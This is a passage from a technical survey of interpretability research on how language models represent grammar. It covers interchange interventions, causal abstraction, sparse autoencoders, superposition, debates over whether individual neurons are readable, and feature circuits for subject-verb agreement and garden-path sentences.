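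The invented four-unit model from earlier shows the effect. It stored "key" as (0, −2, 2, 0) and "cabinets" as (0, 2, −2, 0), and the direction for number was (1, 1, −1, −1). Dividing by 2 gives that direction a length of one, so R = ½(1, 1, −1, −1). The number coordinate is −2 for "key" and 2 for "cabinets", a difference of 4. Swapping it gives

h′ = (0, −2, 2, 0) + 4 × ½(1, 1, −1, −1) = (2, 0, 0, −2)

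This is exactly the vector for "keys". The swap took the plural from "cabinets" and left the meaning of "key" alone.

In a real model nobody knows R in advance, so DAS starts with arbitrary directions and adjusts them, keeping the model's weights fixed, until swaps produce the desired outputs. For agreement, the desired output is "lie" when the source has a plural subject and "lies" when it has a singular one. Because DAS learns from the model's output after the swap, it cannot succeed with a direction that has no influence on the verb, whereas a probe can.

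### Matching a network to an algorithm

If such swaps work, the model may be computing the subject's number as an intermediate step. Causal abstraction is a way to state that claim exactly, by comparing the network with a simple algorithm:

1. Set N to the number of the subject.
2. Output "lie" if N is plural and "lies" if N is singular.

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions have matching effects. A researcher replaces N with its value from another sentence, makes the corresponding swap in the network, and checks that both produce the same verb. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

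τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω gives the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the state of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. Running the altered network and translating the result must give the same answer as running the altered algorithm.

The comparison can separate algorithms that behave alike on most text. Suppose a rival algorithm sets N to the number of the nearest noun. If the base sentence is "The key to the cabinet", the two algorithms predict these verbs after a swap:

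| Source sentence | N is the subject's number | N is the nearest noun's number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The keys to the cabinet | lie | lies |
| The key to the cabinets | lies | lie |
| The keys to the cabinets | lie | lie |

Researchers can train a separate R for each algorithm and measure how often the network gives the verb that the algorithm predicts. This percentage is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

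Geiger and colleagues show in an experiment why the swaps need directions as well as single units. A network was trained to classify whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, with the objects either the same within both pairs or different within both. A natural algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the two results. The researchers could not match this algorithm to groups of individual units, but they could after rotating the space of activations. The network therefore did compute the intermediate results, but in directions spread over many units.

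### Structure shared across filler-gap constructions

Linguists group questions, relative clauses and several other constructions together because each has a filler and a gap. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025), Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald tested whether language models treat these constructions alike. They used Pythia, a family of open models built for research, and mainly reported results for the version with 1.4 billion weights.

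They generated pairs of sentences for seven constructions. One sentence in each pair had a filler, which changed what should follow the verb. These are four of the seven:

| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded question | I know who the man liked (full stop) | I know that the man liked (him) |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked (was) | The boy and the man liked (him) |
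| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked (full stop) | It was clear that the man liked (the boy) |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked (was) | That the man liked (it) |

They used DAS with a single direction. If they successfully swapped the activation along this direction from "I know who the man liked" into "I know that the man liked", a full stop should become more probable relative to "him". They learned a direction for every layer and every token from the filler onwards, using 200 sentence pairs, and tested each one on 400 other sentences. In the most important test, they learned the direction from six constructions and applied it to the seventh.

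Two controls tested for other explanations. The first was subject-verb agreement, which also links two separated words but has no gap. The second compared verbs that take an object, such as "liked", with verbs that don't, such as "ran". This control had the same continuations (a full stop or "him") as some of the filler-gap pairs, so a direction that only made a full stop more likely would have affected it too.

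In single-clause sentences, the directions had a significantly larger effect on the held-out constructions than on either control, at every token position. The versions with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters gave similar results. This is good evidence that Pythia reuses something across different filler-gap constructions, and the controls make it unlikely that the shared element is just the expected next word.

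The sharing was uneven, however. Transfer was weaker when one construction had an animate filler such as "who" and the other had an inanimate one such as "what", even though animacy plays no part in the usual linguistic account of these constructions. Rarer constructions tended to benefit more from directions learned from other constructions. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that common constructions appear often enough in training for a model to develop mechanisms for them, which it then uses for similar, rarer ones. Relative clauses were one exception. They were the most common construction but transferred poorly to others, perhaps because they share few properties with the rarer constructions.

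Distance between the filler and the gap also mattered. The researchers took directions from one-clause sentences and applied them to two-clause sentences, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The directions worked up to the first noun, became much less effective at "said", and recovered by "liked". The early success is unsurprising, because the model can't tell before "said" that a second clause is coming. If the directions captured a general rule for filler-gap dependencies, they should have worked throughout. The imperfect transfer could mean that the model has a noisy version of such a rule, or, as Boguraev and colleagues note, that the constructions have less in common than the theory implies, in people as well as in the model.

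### How models mark plural nouns

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, traced grammatical number from the noun to the verb in Pythia-70m, a very small model with six layers. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They then searched for features that affected subject-verb agreement, rather than learning a direction for number. In each test, they replaced one feature's value in a singular sentence with its value in the plural version, or the reverse.

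They measured the effect on 367 pairs of verb forms. A single pair such as "is" and "are" could mislead, because a feature might affect how often the model uses that verb at all. They also checked two larger models. The table gives the share of the singular-plural gap that the strongest feature in the noun's initial vector closed, for sentences like "The men in the park", which have the same structure as the running example:

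| Model | Plural sentence made singular | Singular sentence made plural |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70m | 63% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 47% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 33% | 67% |

Nearly all the features that mattered had high activations on plural nouns and low activations on singular ones. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mark plurals and treat singular as the default. This fits what they found later in Pythia-70m, where one feature favours singular verbs unless suppressed, and the main effect of a plural noun was to suppress it.

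The conclusion is plausible for Pythia-70m but less secure for the other models. If a model treats a noun as singular unless it has a plural mark, removing the mark should have a larger effect than adding it. That was true of Pythia and mostly true of Gemma, but Llama showed the opposite. The method may also be biased towards this conclusion. A sparse autoencoder has to describe each activation with few features, so its training favours using one feature for whichever grammatical number is less common and none for the other, however the model stores number.

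In Pythia-70m, when other words separated the subject from its verb, the plural signal travelled from the noun to the last token both directly and through the token right after the noun. In "The keys to the cabinet", that token would be "to". Gemma 2B may do something similar, since the word after the subject also received information about the subject.

### When the mapping does the work

All these experiments looked for simple directions or features. Some networks may store information in more complicated ways, which DAS could look for by using a more flexible map than a matrix. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no restriction on the map, almost any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of almost any network that solves it.

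For example, this algorithm also chooses the right verb for "The keys to the cabinet":

1. Set M to "yes" if the subject and the nearest noun have the same number, and to "no" otherwise.
2. If M is "yes", use the verb form that matches the nearest noun. If M is "no", use the other form.

An unrestricted map could match this strange algorithm for agreement to a model just as well as the sensible one. Suppose every sentence produces a different activation. A flexible enough map can identify the sentence from its activation, compute the value M should have, and store it in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the map can convert the result into an activation that makes the network output the verb the algorithm predicts. The intervention then succeeds even though the network never computed M.

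The proof assumes that activations at every layer preserve all information about the input, that every possible output can be produced by some activation at each layer, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps. It also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as they are for text. Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are reasonable for language models, at least approximately.

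The experiments went further than the theorem by finding matches even in networks that could not do the task. The task used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If the two are Juana and Kristi, the model should complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The algorithm's intermediate variable recorded the order of the names. With a non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on untrained Pythia models with random weights. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's performance during training.

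Overly powerful probes raise the same problem, and testing on a random network serves much the same purpose as a control task. The theorem does not directly undermine the grammar results, because those studies used single directions, individual features or whole activations. Restricting the map to linear functions does not entirely remove the problem. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even these maps may have learned part of the task.

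Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but do not think it defeats causal abstraction. In their view, a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense if some map gives complete control over the network in the algorithm's terms, but that alone doesn't make the algorithm a good explanation. Researchers usually want to predict what a system will do in cases they have not tested, so an explanatory map should keep working on new inputs. They compare this to a child who can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match. If the child uses a general notion of sameness, the child should also be able to tell whether two arrows match.

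The random networks fail this test. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their non-linear map had low accuracy. But it did well on new sentences with familiar names, so the result depends on how new the inputs are, and Geiger and colleagues don't specify how new they must be. Geiger and colleagues see some reason to favour linear maps, because later layers can easily use information that a linear function can extract. But small recurrent networks have learned non-linear codes, and they expect the right restriction on maps to vary with the system and the task.

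By this standard, the most convincing results in the grammar studies are those that transferred to another language or to new constructions. A direction found in Gemma using English also changed verbs in Spanish, and filler-gap directions found in Pythia worked on constructions that had not been used to find them. A map that had only memorised its training sentences would be unlikely to do either.

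### Side effects

An intervention can change the output without revealing what a part normally does. In Pythia-70m, Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature that strongly promoted plural verbs when they set it to a high value at the last token of sentences like "The men that the dog sees". But the feature's ordinary values depended on whether "dog", rather than "men", was singular or plural, so the model was not using it to make the main verb agree with "men". Copying values between real runs helps avoid misreading a feature's role in this way, because swapping a feature has little effect if its value hardly differs between the "man" and "men" versions of a sentence.

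Even a swap with realistic values can mislead when part of a model affects the output by interfering with another process. In "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should be singular to agree with "minister". But Pythia-70m copies a plural signal from "lawyers" onto every token of the relative clause, for use in choosing the main verb later. This signal also makes a plural verb more likely inside the clause. Removing it from the last token eliminated much of this interference. A researcher who patched only these sentences would find that the signal affects the verb after "minister" and might wrongly conclude that its function is to help choose that verb.

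Patching measures the total effect of a change through every later part that responds to it. To separate these routes, researchers can patch one part while holding others at their original values. Solinsky and Pakhomov did this to tell direct links between features from indirect ones. This method only rules out routes researchers have already found, so a link that looks direct may still pass through a part they did not hold fixed.

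## Splitting distributed representations into features

Most of the experiments so far began with a property linguists had already named, such as grammatical number, and searched the activations for it. Researchers can also start from the activations, using an automatic procedure to break them into parts and then working out what each part represents. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which Solinsky and Pakhomov used to find plural features in Pythia. The method relies on two hypotheses about how models store information.

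### Directions and superposition

According to the linear representation hypothesis, each property of the text has its own direction in the space of activations. An activation x is then roughly a weighted sum of directions:

x ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Each v is a feature's direction, and its f measures how strongly that feature is present at this token. In the invented four-unit model, the vector for "keys", (2, 0, 0, −2), is exactly the sum of the plural direction, (1, 1, −1, −1), and a direction for key words, (1, −1, 1, −1). Subtracting the plural direction from the key-word direction gives (0, −2, 2, 0), the vector for "key".

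The superposition hypothesis is the further claim that models represent more features than their activations have dimensions. This differs from single units having several meanings, although the two are easy to confuse, as the title of the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests. In the four-unit model every unit is ambiguous, but there are only two properties in four dimensions, so rotating the axes could give each property its own unit. Under superposition, no rotation can give every feature its own unit, because there are more features than axes.

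### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case has three features and two dimensions. Their directions can point 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−½, √3/2), v₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

To read feature 1, a later layer multiplies the activation by v₁, number by number, and adds the results. If only feature 1 is present, with a strength of 1, the reading is 1. If only feature 2 is present, at the same strength, the reading should be 0, but it is −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. This unwanted amount is called interference.

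| Features present | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes all the interference when only one feature is present. With two features, both readings come out at half strength, and with all three, the activation is zero, so the features can't be recovered.

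The wheel therefore works better than separate axes if the features rarely occur together. Suppose each feature is present at 1% of tokens, independently of the others. Two or more then coincide at about 0.03% of tokens. Giving features 1 and 2 an axis each and leaving out feature 3 would lose feature 3 at the 1% of tokens where it is present. The average squared error of the readings is about 0.00015 for the wheel and 0.01 for the separate axes. If each feature were present half the time, the wheel would be slightly worse, with an error of 0.56 against 0.5.

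In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks that arranged features in this way. Activations with more dimensions have room for many more directions. In the 1,600 dimensions of GPT2-XL, two random directions typically interfere by only about 0.025, so a model could represent far more than 1,600 features if few of them were present at once.

Grammatical number is common, since almost every noun is singular or plural. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), toy models give the most common and most important features their own dimensions, while rarer features share dimensions. Number might therefore be easier to find than most features. The same paper found examples of both dedicated and shared dimensions in real language models.

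### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns the directions from a large collection of activations. It has two steps:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation x into a list of feature values f, which is usually much longer than x. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from the list. Each column of the matrix W_dec is one feature's direction, and together the columns form the dictionary. Without a further constraint the network could use thousands of features for every token, so training minimises

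loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of features above zero)

A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Training works by small adjustments, but the number of active features changes only in jumps, so early sparse autoencoders penalised the sum of the feature values instead. That penalty also pushes the values of useful features too low, which later designs try to avoid.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer. The transformer's feed-forward block had 512 neurons, the numbers in the middle of the block after the non-linear function. The autoencoder extracted more than 4,000 features, including ones for Hebrew text, legal language and DNA sequences. A human evaluator who did not know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret. Researchers have since extended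 the method to much larger models. A variant called a crosscoder learns one dictionary for several layers or checkpoints.

The four-noun example shows a problem for anyone looking for grammar. A dictionary with four entries can rebuild all four vectors perfectly in at least two ways:

| Dictionary | Active for "keys" | Active features per word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| plural, singular, key word, cabinet word | plural, key word | 2 |
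| "keys", "key", "cabinets", "cabinet" | "keys" | 1 |

The loss is lower for the dictionary of whole words because it represents each word with one active feature instead of two. A researcher inspecting that dictionary would find no plural feature, even though the model has a plural direction and may use it to choose verbs. Whole words would need 2,000 entries to cover the singular and plural forms of 1,000 nouns, while separate features for number and meaning would need only 1,002. A small dictionary might therefore contain a plural feature that a larger one lacks.

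Real dictionaries have similar problems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists splitting and absorption among the method's known failures. In splitting, a general feature breaks up into specific ones as the dictionary grows. In absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs, so a plural feature might be active for most plural nouns but not for "keys".

### From a direction to a label

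Training finds a direction for each feature but doesn't describe what the feature represents. A person or another language model reads the passages in which the feature is most active and writes a short description, such as "plural nouns". To test the description, researchers give it and some new passages to a model that has not seen the feature's values, and ask that model to predict where the feature will be active. They can also change the feature's value while the original model runs, to see whether the output changes as the description implies. Some newer methods describe a whole activation in a sentence instead of describing features one at a time.

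How well a feature's label scores depends on the test passages. If a feature is active for "keys", "doors" and "windows", both "plural nouns" and "parts of a house" are reasonable labels. Random passages rarely mention houses, so the second label could score well against them even if it were wrong. Testing the feature on "door" and "presidents" would distinguish the two labels. Labels for grammatical features therefore need the kind of controlled comparison that minimal pairs provide.

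### Shared grammatical features in 23 languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, used sparse autoencoders to find out whether models represent number, gender, tense and similar properties separately for each language. They studied Llama-3-8B, trained on text that was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages. The test sentences came from those 23 languages, including English, French, Hebrew and Turkish, and had grammatical labels for every word.

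For each property in each language, they trained a linear probe on activations from layer 16, in the middle of the model. They trained the autoencoders at the same layer on 250 million tokens of mostly English text. They then estimated how much each feature affected a probe:

effect ≈ (slope of the probe's score with respect to the feature) × (change in the feature)

This approximates the effect of patching each feature, but a single backward pass gives all the slopes at once. Brinkmann and colleagues used a slower, more accurate version and kept the 32 features with the largest effects for each probe.

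The sets for the same property in different languages overlapped by up to 50%, or about 21 shared features for two sets of 32. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. Sets for different properties overlapped by 13.9% on average, so most of the sharing does not come from a few features that affect everything. Singular and masculine overlapped much more, by 40.6%, probably because many languages mark both with one ending or pronoun.

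Removing every feature that appeared in the sets of at least two languages lowered the average accuracy of Llama's probes to 61%, which is close to chance. Removing only the quarter of those features shared by the most languages lowered it to 64%, so a small set shared across many languages accounted for nearly all of the fall. That is more interesting than the fall itself, which is unsurprising because Brinkmann and colleagues had picked features that the probes relied on.

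To test whether the features also affected what Llama wrote, they set one feature to a multiple of its highest normal value at the latest token while Llama translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. The sentences included pairs such as "The parents near the cars were" and "The parent near the cars was". They ran 64 translations for each setting and used the probes to check whether the tense, gender or number had changed. Setting a single feature often changed the intended property, though not for every property, and rarely changed the others.

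These results extend what Ferrando and Costa-jussà found for English and Spanish to more properties and to less closely related languages. They are weaker evidence about how the model normally works than results from patching with natural values. Brinkmann and colleagues had to push the features beyond their usual range and adjust the amount for each property and language, and the model sometimes produced nonsense. Some features that strongly affected the probes had little effect on the translations.

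### What the dictionary leaves out

Sparse autoencoders do not reconstruct activations exactly. When Brinkmann and colleagues changed a feature, they added the reconstruction error back unchanged, so the model kept the information that the autoencoder had missed.

A model performs worse when an autoencoder's reconstructions replace its activations and the leftover error is not added back. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at one layer with the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model predict text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A circuit made of features from several layers would need several such replacements. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that this seemed right but that converting prediction scores into computing power is difficult.

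Published scores often make the autoencoder's error look small because the baseline for comparison is deleting the layer's output. Suppose a model's prediction loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, is normally 2. The loss rises to 12 when the layer's output is set to zero, and to 2.3 when the output is replaced with the autoencoder's reconstruction. By this measure the autoencoder "recovers" 97% of the loss, but an increase from 2 to 2.3 can be equivalent to undoing a large part of training.

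A tiny increase in average prediction error could hide a serious grammatical omission, because only a few tokens in a text are verbs whose form depends on a distant subject. A reconstruction could lose the information that "keys" is plural and still let the model predict nearly every other token just as well. Researchers studying agreement therefore need to measure how well the reconstruction preserves the model's preference for "lie" over "lies".

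### Different random seeds, different dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same language model and text, changing only the random seed. For dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. This suggests that the features in a dictionary are not simply the model's own, since training the autoencoder again should find those same features.

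The other 70% may still be meaningful. One dictionary might have a feature for plural nouns and another might have separate features for plural animals, plural tools and so on, with both describing real patterns in the activations. A list or count of features therefore depends on both the model and how a particular autoencoder divides up its activations. A claim such as "the model has a plural feature" is safer if the feature turns up in several dictionaries and has the same effect on verbs in each.

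### Features in untrained networks

Sparse autoencoders also find plausible features in models that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many small regions without correcting for false positives.

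The paper collects similar failures in interpretability research. In one, Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders produce apparently interpretable features even from transformers with random weights. This may be because the text already has the structure and a random network largely preserves it. If "keys" always starts as the same random vector, an autoencoder can learn a feature for "keys" even if the model has learned no English. Or random networks may add structure of their own. Heap and colleagues did find that some features in trained models clearly came from learned computation, but the usual average scores often failed to identify them.

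*The Dead Salmons* gives an example with a randomly initialised BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some activation patterns correlated with whether a review was positive or negative, and a probe could predict this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the weak correlations, but not effects that are larger than chance and no larger than those in an untrained network.

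The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis again on copies of the model with randomised weights. With B copies, a researcher can calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained model) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 copies matches the trained model, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. For probing, this test removed some false discoveries and made other effects much smaller. Researchers can also randomise a single block, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained checkpoint, depending on which explanation they want to rule out.

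Results from random networks cast more doubt on features for single words than on abstract grammatical ones. Before training, the vectors for "keys" and "cabinets" have nothing in common that would mark them both as plural. The grammatical features that Brinkmann and colleagues found in many languages are therefore unlikely to come from the starting vectors alone, although running their analysis on a randomised Llama would be a better test.

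A comparison with random networks cannot settle every doubt, because several incompatible explanations may fit the trained model equally well, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. For example, both dictionaries for the four nouns rebuild every vector perfectly. The sparsity penalty favors one of them because the researcher prefers few active features, which is not evidence about what the model uses. *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, with a measure of uncertainty, and using more varied interventions to narrow them down. In the four-noun model, a researcher could add the plural direction to a new noun and check whether the verb becomes plural, which a dictionary of whole words gives no reason to expect.

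### Curves and circles

Some concepts may not fit on a single direction at all. Brinkmann and colleagues point to work by Engels and colleagues on features with circular shapes. Days of the week are a natural example. A model could place them at equal steps around a circle, with day k at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

If a model represents the days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle, the direction pointing at Monday gives a reading of 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Sunday and Tuesday, so the reading cannot distinguish the day before from the day after. A second direction can distinguish them, but then the concept is the whole circle and neither direction has a sensible name by itself. A sparse autoencoder might instead learn seven features, one for each day. These would reconstruct the activations well and each would have a clear label, but the labels would not show that Sunday is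 next to Monday.

English grammatical number has two values, so a single direction can represent it. Syntax trees are harder because they consist of relations between words. In "The keys to the cabinet lie there", for example, "keys" is the subject of "lie". Hewitt and Manning's probe found such relations in the distances between activations, but a standard sparse autoencoder describes each activation separately. It can include a feature for "subject of the sentence", but it can't directly represent which words are related.

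### The case for reading neurons directly

This effort might be unnecessary if the neurons themselves were readable. Nick Cammarata, of the AI company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most of them are. He worked on some of the research that convinced the field otherwise, and now thinks he and others misread it.

Much of Cammarata's evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that researchers had used as a standard example. One well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, adding architectural improvements that later designers had introduced to help deep networks learn. He found 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes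 were also interpretable. In the smaller ones, neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general, instead of mixing unrelated things.

He also re-examined a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They had taken this as a sign of superposition and thought that later neurons recovered the car feature from the combination. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron does this, and he knows of no published circuit in which a feature is spread across unrelated neurons and then recovered.

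The essay reports a preliminary audit of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B. The audit counts each neuron's positive and negative values separately, as two "poles". About 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models. He thinks many neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs began with one job and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", in which the "i" and the "y" are no longer adjacent.

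Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis. The claim already had some support, including from *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), whose conclusion is its title.

Goodfire followed the essay with more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' values to zero raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given a neuron's description, another model distinguished passages that strongly activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. That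 model also predicted a neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.

The 95% result is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. The 73% result comes from a more demanding test, but it covers only strong activations. Both come from one model, and the sparsity result also depends on whether one counts the share of neurons or their number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. Even if each neuron had a clear label, explaining one prediction could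 involve a very large number of them.

A separate study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), supports the idea that neurons look more confusing than they are. It examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responded to both a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. In both cases it made the token "John" more likely, as in John the Ripper and John the evangelist. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. However, making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so facts were still distributed even though the individual neurons were readable.

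Other researchers are unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford, who worked on the filler-gap experiments in Pythia, called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings are understood. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Nanda also disputes the claim. Hilton's objection could hold even if most neurons have sensible labels, because knowing what a neuron responds to is only a small part of knowing how the network computes its output.

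One clear example from grammar supports Cammarata's view. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a neuron for grammatical number in Gemma 2B whose two poles had related, easily described functions, one for plural subjects and one for singular. But that neuron relied on a signal from an attention head, and labels for neurons do not explain how the signal got there.

Superposition may also be more common in the residual stream than among neurons. Linsefors (2026) argues for this in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, partly because the residual stream needs more compression and partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. In GPT2-XL, the 6,400 neurons in each of the 48 layers all add to the same 1,600 numbers per token. If Linsefors is right, researchers could often interpret the feed-forward blocks neuron by neuron, but would still need directions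 or learned features to follow the plural signal from "keys" to "cabinet".

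## Tracing how features combine into a computation

An explanation of how a model gets from "The keys to the cabinet" to "lie" must include the connections between features as well as the features themselves. It must show which features at "keys" affect which features at "cabinet", and how those change the scores of "lie" and "lies". Researchers call the connected parts that carry out one task a circuit. The parts are called nodes, which can be features, neurons or whole attention heads, and the connections between them are called edges.

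### A circuit for subject-verb agreement

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, searched Pythia-70m for circuits made of features. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of its attention and feed-forward blocks and on the residual stream. They treated the autoencoders' reconstruction error as a separate node so that the model's output stayed the same.

The test sentences came in pairs that differed only in the number of the subject. They covered four constructions, the last of which has the structure of the running example:

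| Construction | Example | Verb forms compared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | The parents | is, are |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes, like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does, do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has, have |

A node's score is the change in the model's verb preference when the node takes its value from the other sentence in the pair. Marks and colleagues estimated this change from slopes, as Brinkmann and colleagues did for their probes, but a single slope can give the wrong estimate. If the verb preference changes only when a feature's value is between 0 and 1, and the feature drops from 3 to 0, the slope at 3 is zero and so is the estimated effect. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the slope over ten points between the two values. They kept the nodes whose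 estimated effect passed a threshold and chose the edges in a similar way.

To find out whether the remaining circuit was sufficient, they fixed every node outside it at its average value over the test sentences and measured

faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

Faithfulness compares the average verb preference in the full model, with only the circuit working, and in a baseline where every node is fixed at its average. If the preference were 3 in the full model, 2 with only the circuit working and 0 in the baseline, faithfulness would be 67%.

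A feature circuit with fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance, while a circuit of single neurons needed about 1,500 to recover half. Disabling a few of the feature nodes destroyed the model's ability to choose the verb. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of features, because some of the nodes are error terms, and each counts as one node even though it is a whole vector that nobody can interpret. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely damaged the circuits. Marks and colleagues also used "neuron" for any single unit of an activation, including units of the residual stream, so their result doesn't test Cammarata's claim that feed-forward neurons are readable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) is more favourable to neurons.

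Marks and colleagues labelled by hand an 86-node circuit that Pythia-70m uses for agreement across a relative clause. The circuit has two routes. In the first, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote all matching verb forms. The second starts the same way, but then features that mark the boundaries of relative clauses and prepositional phrases carry this information to the end of the clause. The circuit for agreement across prepositional phrases overlapped considerably with this one. Pythia-70m therefore seems to process "The keys to the cabinet" and "The keys that the guards like" in much the same way, although linguists assign them different structures.

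This account of agreement is readable, but the 86 nodes had a faithfulness of only 0.21. A lower threshold would have recovered more of the model's preference but left more nodes to label.

### Two readings of an unfinished sentence

In "After the politician signed the bill", the bill may be what the politician signed or the subject of a new clause, as in "After the politician signed the bill was law". Psycholinguists call sentences like the longer one garden-path sentences, because readers tend to assume the bill is what was signed and slow down when that turns out to be wrong. Psycholinguists disagree about whether people consider one structure at a time or several at once.

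Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, used feature circuits to study the same question in Pythia-70m and Gemma 2 2B. In some of their sentences, "signed the bill" can be followed by a comma, which makes "the bill" the object of "signed", or by "was", which makes it the subject of a new clause. Others, like "The guitarist knew the song", can end there, with "the song" as the object, or continue with "was too long", which makes it a subject. Pythia preferred the object reading for the "signed" sentences and the subject reading for the "knew" sentences.

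Most features in Pythia's circuits were in the early layers and responded to single words, including "the", which should favour neither reading. In later layers, Hanna and Mueller found features for subjects, objects and the ends of subordinate clauses. To test these on the "signed" sentences, they switched on the subject features and switched off the object features at the last noun, and adjusted the clause features to match. This reversed Pythia's preference, while changing the same number of random features had no effect.

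Features for both readings were active at once. On average, more than half of the features for each reading were active, which could not happen if every sentence activated features for only one reading. A separate probe for the link between the verb and the noun also gave some probability to each structure. This is good evidence that Pythia represents both possibilities, though not that it builds two complete parses or represents them as incompatible. Hanna and Mueller likewise distinguish between representing an ambiguity and recognising it.

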